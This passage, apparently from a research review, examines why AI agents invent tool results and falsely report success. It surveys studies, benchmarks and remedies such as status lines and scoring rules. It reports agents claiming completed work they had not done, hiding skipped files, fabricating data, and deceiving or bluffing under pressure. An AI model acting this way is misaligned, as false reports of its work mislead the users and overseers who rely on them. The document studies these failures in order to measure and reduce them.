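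Advani also tested whether an LLM judge could spot false successes, using AUROC, the probability that the judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five judges with five different prompts never exceeded 0.65, even when some of them received the full task specification, which fits the weakness of LLM judges seen in the last section. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, but at a practical setting half of the runs it flagged were false alarms.

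### Reports that are partly true

Some ways of measuring honesty leave no room for a mixed report. *MCAIR* (2026) defines an unfaithful report by comparing two yes-or-no judgements, whether the agent completed the task and whether its report claims it did. Advani's second data set, from a benchmark of personal apps called AppWorld, relies on a status field that agents fill with either "success" or "fail". Among failed runs with a status, 75.8% were marked "success". An agent that had finished three of four steps had no way to record that in the field. These measures are useful for counting false claims of completion, but they can't be evidence that reports are naturally binary.

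Studies of longer tasks find that agents write reports mixing true and false claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its branch and reported "Done". It had uploaded the branch to the main repository, but the pull request it was meant to update followed a branch in a contributor's copy, so the pull request wasn't updated. In another case, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every finding, but the page still requested 100 at a time. Both agents had done real work but overstated what it achieved, perhaps without any sign that something was missing.

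An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on reviews that required reading a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. No tool had to fail, so the study doesn't test claim (c) directly. It does suggest that when a task has many parts, agents often don't mention the ones they missed, rather than admitting the gap or inventing results.

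### Giving the model a way to report failure

If models misreport failures partly because nobody has told them what else to do, an instruction in the prompt should help. Sethi and colleagues examined the prompts of nine frameworks for building agents and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. They then tested adding an instruction that required the model to write a status line, either OK or FAILED, before answering. The model had to choose FAILED if the tool had returned an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder, unreadable text or data of the wrong shape.

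With the status instruction, dishonest responses fell from 97 of the 688 items (14.1%) to six (0.87%). The instruction improved 92 items and made one worse. Two other instructions, which told the model to verify the tool's result but didn't name a failure state, left 4.5% and 6.5% of responses dishonest. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an accepted alternative to answering. But the status instruction also defines what counts as a failure, which may explain some of the improvement.

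The line also helped in existing frameworks, but less. On a held-out set of items, dishonesty fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with the prompt from CrewAI, one of the nine frameworks, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex's prompt, and from 12.1% to 5.8% with the smolagents prompt. Software can also read the line. At least 99.7% of the responses marked FAILED were honest reports, while nearly half of the responses that omitted the line were fabrications, so a missing line is a useful warning.

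Zhu and colleagues tried something similar. In one version of their prompt, they told the model not to claim anything it hadn't observed and to disclose the failure. In a stricter version, they required an evidence report with four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

| Model | False success, ordinary prompt | With an instruction to be transparent | With the four-field report |
|---|---|---|---|
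| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| Average of the six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

The share of useful responses rose at the same time, from 74.9% to 98.8%, because the models still suggested what the user could do next. In the ordinary-prompt column, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest rate of false success and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the lowest, so these results don't suggest that better models are more honest under pressure. Claude did much better with a plain instruction, while Nemotron barely changed until it had to fill in the four fields. Zhu and colleagues changed the wording, the rules and the format together, so they can't tell which change caused the improvement.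 The annotators could also recognise the four-field answers from their layout.

On the 92 items that improved, the same model received the same unusable result with and without the status line. If it could correctly write FAILED when asked, it could tell a placeholder from a balance, so its earlier fabrications didn't come from an inability to recognise the problem. It may have stated a value anyway, without explicit instruction to do so, partly because its training rewarded guessing.

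This argument has a gap, because a model that wrote FAILED every time would improve just as much. Ruling that out requires control tasks in which the tool works. Zhu and colleagues had none and acknowledge this. Sethi and colleagues say a good defence should preserve the use of valid results, but they had no such controls either, since all their items return something unusable. These two studies therefore don't show how often a status line or an evidence report would make an agent reject a valid result.

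Kaynar and colleagues partly tested a simpler remedy by telling agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value that didn't come from a tool. The share of right answers barely changed, from 45.6% to 44.9%, so the agents didn't give up on tasks they could solve. Wrong or unsupported answers fell from about 15% to 6% after permission denials, but went from 38% to 40% with partial data. An instruction to be honest about failures can't help an agent that hasn't noticed one. A status line would probably have the same limit, since the agent that added up half of the revenue table would likely have written OK.

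For failures of that kind, the tool has to change. Li and colleagues tested one such change by listing a search filter's accepted values in the part of the tool description that software can check. Before the change, the models chose an unaccepted value in all 88 attempts and got an empty result. Afterwards, they did so in none of 89 attempts. A tool that returns half a table could likewise report how many rows it left out.

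## Why models invent tool results

The parser in Gurram's text loop let invented results reach the user, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote them. Researchers have proposed several reasons, including the text the model learned from and the way its training treats guesses. These could all be true at once, but each would lead to invention in different situations, so the evidence can favour one over another in a given setting.

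### Results as likely text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Documents that show a command usually show its output next, so a patient record is a likely continuation of a call to `get_patient_record`, whether or not any software has run the query. If this is the cause, invented results should have the right form and generic contents, and should be most common where nothing stops the model after it writes a call.

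Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) give an example of an invented tool result in *The Reasoning Trap*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to find a restaurant's address with a tool named `get_restaurant_address`, but gave it no tools. The model claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA", which is obviously fake and reads like sample output from a manual. It added that the address might vary, since several cities could have a restaurant of that name. When asked for reviews of a different restaurant, the same model replied that it had no such tool and suggested some review sites.

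Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason to expect errors after pretraining, even if every training document is accurate. They compare writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Their test for the easier task is half valid statements and half random plausible errors. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove that

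error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous plausible statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people the training text never mentions. Nobody can tell true claims about such facts from false ones much better than by chance, so the misclassification rate is close to one half. There are also 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V| / |E| is tiny. The bound on the error rate is then close to 100%.

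A model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", which counts as valid, but it would then match its training text badly. Kalai and colleagues therefore attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of text, and think it matters little that the model writes one word at a time. A record that a clinic created this morning is an extreme case, because no training document contains it. The only good continuation is to admit not knowing what the record says, and training text may rarely show such an admission straight after a command.

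Pretraining can't be the only cause, though. In Yin and colleagues' test without tools, the hallucination rate was 1.0% for the standard version of Kimi-K2, a very large model from 2025, and 62.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small one from 2024. Both presumably saw plenty of commands followed by output in pretraining, so differences in size and later training must account for much of the gap.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

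Later training is supposed to correct such habits, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common scoring rules work against this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *c* points, and an admission of ignorance earns 0. A model that would be right with probability *p* can expect p − c(1 − p) points from answering. Answering therefore beats admitting ignorance when

p > c / (1 + c)

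If a wrong answer costs nothing, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. If it costs 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. To set a confidence threshold *t*, the scorer has to charge t / (1 − t) points for an error. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 sets the threshold at about 67%.)

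Now suppose every tool in the clinic returns an empty result. The agent could still make several claims, each of which the grader might accept. The chances of acceptance below are illustrative, and an honest failure report scores 0 in every row.

| Claim | Chance that the grader accepts it | Expected score if errors are free | Expected score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient takes warfarin | 5% | 0.05 | −2.80 |
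| The two drugs do not interact | 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| The appointment is booked, and the grader checks the calendar | 0% | 0 | −3.00 |
| The appointment is booked, and the grader reads only the message | 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The incentive is strongest for questions with few possible answers, which may partly explain why models so often complied when users demanded a yes or no. The incentive also depends on what the grader checks. An invented booking gets no credit if the grader checks the calendar, but it gets credit even under the heavy penalty if the grader reads only the message, because the penalty applies only to errors that the grader catches.

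Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They add that search access doesn't solve the problem, because this scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but not that it causes invented tool results. Benchmark scores aren't training rewards, so the incentive can only affect a model through developers who choose training methods that raise their scores. Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different penalties for errors. A direct test would train two copies of a model, penalizing errors in only one, and compare what they report after an empty tool result.

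### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In reinforcement learning, the scoring rule shapes the model directly, because the model attempts a task many times and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. Yin and colleagues used a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of responses to each prompt and training favours a response according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. Suppose one of eight responses is a lucky guess with a reward of 1, and the other seven are honest admissions with a reward of 0. The average is 0.125, so training pushes the model towards the guess with a weight of 0.875 and away from each admission with a weight of 0.125.

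The Interconnects newsletter post *OpenAI's o3* interprets the 2025 reasoning model's invented actions as a side effect of heavy training of this kind. Yin and colleagues tested the idea. For each of 296 tools, they had GPT-4o write two requests that a model could answer only with that tool. They gave the model no tools for one request and one irrelevant tool for the other. The language model DeepSeek-R1 judged whether each response contained a hallucination. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on synthetic tool tasks, once with a required reasoning step before each action and once without.

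| Version of the model | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without the reasoning step | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with the reasoning step | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, with a prompt not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, with preference training for honesty | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

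A general loss of ability doesn't explain the jump to 90.2%. The trained model's score on a standard instruction-following test fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and its multi-turn tool-use score rose from 13.6 to 23.5. Training on school mathematics problems without tools also raised hallucination.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning step. However, the model trained with that step also learned the tool tasks much better, so it may have acquired a stronger habit of calling tools. To tell these explanations apart, they would have to compare models with the same reward.

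We can't tell how much of the 90.2% hallucination rate comes from invented results. Under DeepSeek-R1's instructions, a response counts as hallucinated if it invents a result or merely tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. In a normal harness, such an attempt would return an error, and the model could then report the failure honestly. A model fresh from training on tool calls would probably make many such attempts.

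Comparisons between existing models show the same pattern, but with smaller effects. Qwen3-8B, from 2025, lets the user switch its reasoning on or off. With no tool available, it hallucinated in about 12 of 296 responses with reasoning off and 16 with it on, a difference that could easily be chance. With an irrelevant tool, the counts were about 107 and 168, a difference much less likely to be chance. Among larger models, the hallucination rate without tools was 10.8% for DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, and 17.6% for its 2025 reasoning counterpart, R1. For Kimi-K2, it was 1.0% in the standard version and 4.4% in the reasoning version. The reasoning version had the higher rate in every pair that Yin and colleagues tested, but none of these models is from 2026.

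More reasoning doesn't always lead to more invention. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their agents, the agents gave wrong or unsupported answers more often. These agents had working tools and could use the reasoning to notice bad data, whereas a model with no suitable tool has no data to check.

Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause in the model's internal representations, but the amount these changed during training doesn't explain the hallucination rate well. After the mathematics training, representations of mathematics problems stayed close to the original ones, with a similarity above 0.9 out of 1. For tool requests, the similarity fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers, which suggests that training one skill disturbed another. The model trained on tool tasks hallucinated in 90.2% of cases, even though its representations of tool requests changed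 less than that. Its similarity was about 0.86 to 0.88 for both mathematics problems and tool requests.

### Whether honesty costs ability

Preference training, the last remedy in the table, uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. Yin and colleagues trained the model to prefer admitting that it had no suitable tool over inventing one, and a correct call over a needless refusal. The reward fell from 0.45 to 0.34, losing nearly half the gain from reinforcement learning, and hallucination was still above its original level. They conclude that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but testing two remedies on one small model can't establish that.

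*Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported a more hopeful result with a method called Relign, which gave the model two extra actions, asking for different tools and talking to the user. The model first learned these actions from 10,000 examples, of which 3,000 had the wrong tools and 3,000 lacked information that a call required. Preference training then taught it to rank correct calls above the two new actions, and the new actions above hallucinated calls. Simple right-or-wrong scoring gives zero to both the new actions and hallucinated calls.

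After Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, was trained to defer, the average share of hallucinated calls in a task fell from 50.8% to 14.6%. The share of tasks it passed without relying on a hallucinated call rose from 65.3% to 77.2%. Its accuracy on a separate set of programming interfaces also improved by 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points, so training a model to defer doesn't have to make it worse at using tools.

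Xu and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean calling the wrong tool, repeating a call needlessly, making a malformed call or inventing an argument. They don't count invented results, so their method, Relign, may reduce those less than it reduces the errors they count. Their test also suits Relign, because 610 of its 958 tasks have the same kinds of defect as the training examples. GPT-4o both selected the training pairs and scored the test.

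The results for the separate stages suggest why Relign worked better. Preference training alone lowered Llama's hallucination rate only to 46.1%, while learning the new actions from examples lowered it to 23.4%. This fits the finding that a required status line sharply reduced dishonest answers, since both methods give the model something definite to do when it can't answer. Xu and colleagues also found that training on more examples of successful tool use didn't reduce hallucination. They suggest that such data contain too few cases where the model should stop, much as the pretraining account would predict.

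### Lost access to earlier reasoning

Another proposed cause applies to conversations with several turns. In 2025 the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 and found that it claimed actions it couldn't have taken, such as running code on its own laptop. One cause Transluce proposed is that OpenAI's reasoning models have access to the reasoning behind the message they are writing, but not behind their earlier messages. If a user asks how the model got an earlier answer, it has to reconstruct the method from the visible text, and having run code is a plausible explanation.

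This is a hypothesis, and it can't explain inventions in a first reply, where there is no earlier reasoning to lose. It also seems weaker for agents with a full log of their calls. If the receptionist asks whether the agent really checked the two drugs, the call and its observation should still be in the model's input, unless the harness has removed them. Asking the same follow-up question with and without the earlier reasoning would test the hypothesis. If lost reasoning is the cause, restoring it should reduce the invented accounts.

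### Whether the model knows that it is inventing

In most of these cases, the model's input contains no tool result, so the model has the information it needs to detect that the result is missing. It is harder to determine whether the model uses that information when it writes its answer.

Some evidence comes from a model's written reasoning. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, to work through a short factorisation program by hand, exactly as written, and to check afterwards whether it had skipped any steps. The program tries one divisor after another, which takes about 2,500 rounds for the prime number they chose. They report that difficult requests like this one frequently expose intentional deception in the model's reasoning. The case is close to fabricated execution, since the user wants the output of a procedure that the model is unlikely to carry out.

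However, written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produced the answer, so it is imperfect evidence of why a model invented a result. Halstead and Westover also chose requests that are difficult to answer honestly. The unchecked reasoning in Advani's failed customer-service runs looks more like carelessness than a plan to mislead.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that activations carry information about whether a statement is accurate. For tool use, Yin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations to distinguish correct responses from hallucinated responses to the same requests. In the best layers, the classifier was right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

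That is a weak signal. The formula they give also scores the classifier on the same labelled examples they describe building it from, so it might do worse on new ones. Even a perfect classifier wouldn't prove that the model knows it is inventing. The activations could differ simply because the model is about to write "I have no such tool" in one case and a street address in the other.

The best evidence on whether models recognise failed tool results comes from asking them. When Sethi and colleagues required a status line, the model could usually recognise a failed result. This doesn't show that it had recognised failures in the runs without that requirement, because the instruction may have prompted a check that the model otherwise skips. Sethi and colleagues also cite research showing that models can detect many unanswerable questions but don't reliably decline to answer them.

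### Error, bluff or deception

Whether an invented tool result is an error, a bluff or deception depends on what information the model used. It is an error if the model treats the result as real. It is a bluff if the model offers a plausible answer with little confidence, as Kalai and colleagues say students do when they guess in written exams. It is deception only if the model represents the claim as false and makes it anyway so that the reader will believe it.

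Some cases are best described as errors. In a text loop with no stop sequence, the model's invented record appears exactly where a real one would, so a final answer that follows from it may be faithful to everything in the model's context. The agent that added up half of a revenue table also made an error, since it had no indication that rows were missing.

Bluffing seems to explain many of the answers to redacted or corrupted values, because the model could identify the problem when asked but otherwise gave an answer. It explains the Foodville address less well, because a bluff should at least be believable. The address looks more like the result of a model filling in a familiar format.

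Some evidence also points to deception. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that many leading models of the time lied under pressure. Ignorance therefore can't explain all the false statements models make. But the benchmark doesn't specifically test reports about tools, and a model under pressure to please the user can give a false report without aiming to mislead them.

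Different causes require different remedies. In tests on models that state things they believe to be false, Anthropic got the best results from training against deception in general and from prompts that encourage honesty. Neither would help an agent that has failed to notice missing rows. The remedy for bluffing is a scoring rule that penalizes guesses, with a grader that can detect them.

### Which explanations predict a binary pattern

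Text prediction should produce all-or-nothing failure only where the model can write its own observations. There, the first invented result becomes part of the text, later steps build on it, and the run ends with a complete report but no work done. Where the harness inserts real observations, the model can repeat real values and has only the gaps to fill. Some runs should then be mixed, such as two real lookups followed by an invented booking.

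If guessing is rewarded, a model should make an all-or-nothing choice on each claim, but how much it invents over a whole run should vary by degree. When a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank, the model should state something for every missing value and never admit a gap. But a working tool makes a right answer more likely, so a model that maximises its score should call the tool first and guess only where the call fails. This incentive gives an agent no reason to skip its tools from the start, unless the grader is as likely to accept an invented answer as a real one.

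If reinforcement learning for reasoning makes agents more likely to call tools, those with suitable tools should fail to start less often, while those without should invent more tool results. A larger share of the failures among agents with suitable tools should then come partway through a task. Yin and colleagues tested only single-step requests, so their results can't show how far an agent would get in a longer run.

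If lost reasoning causes agents to invent results, failures should be graded, with an agent doing real work and later giving a false account of how it did it. Training agents to defer should also make outcomes more varied, because an agent missing a patient number can ask for it instead of calling the tool blindly or inventing a record.
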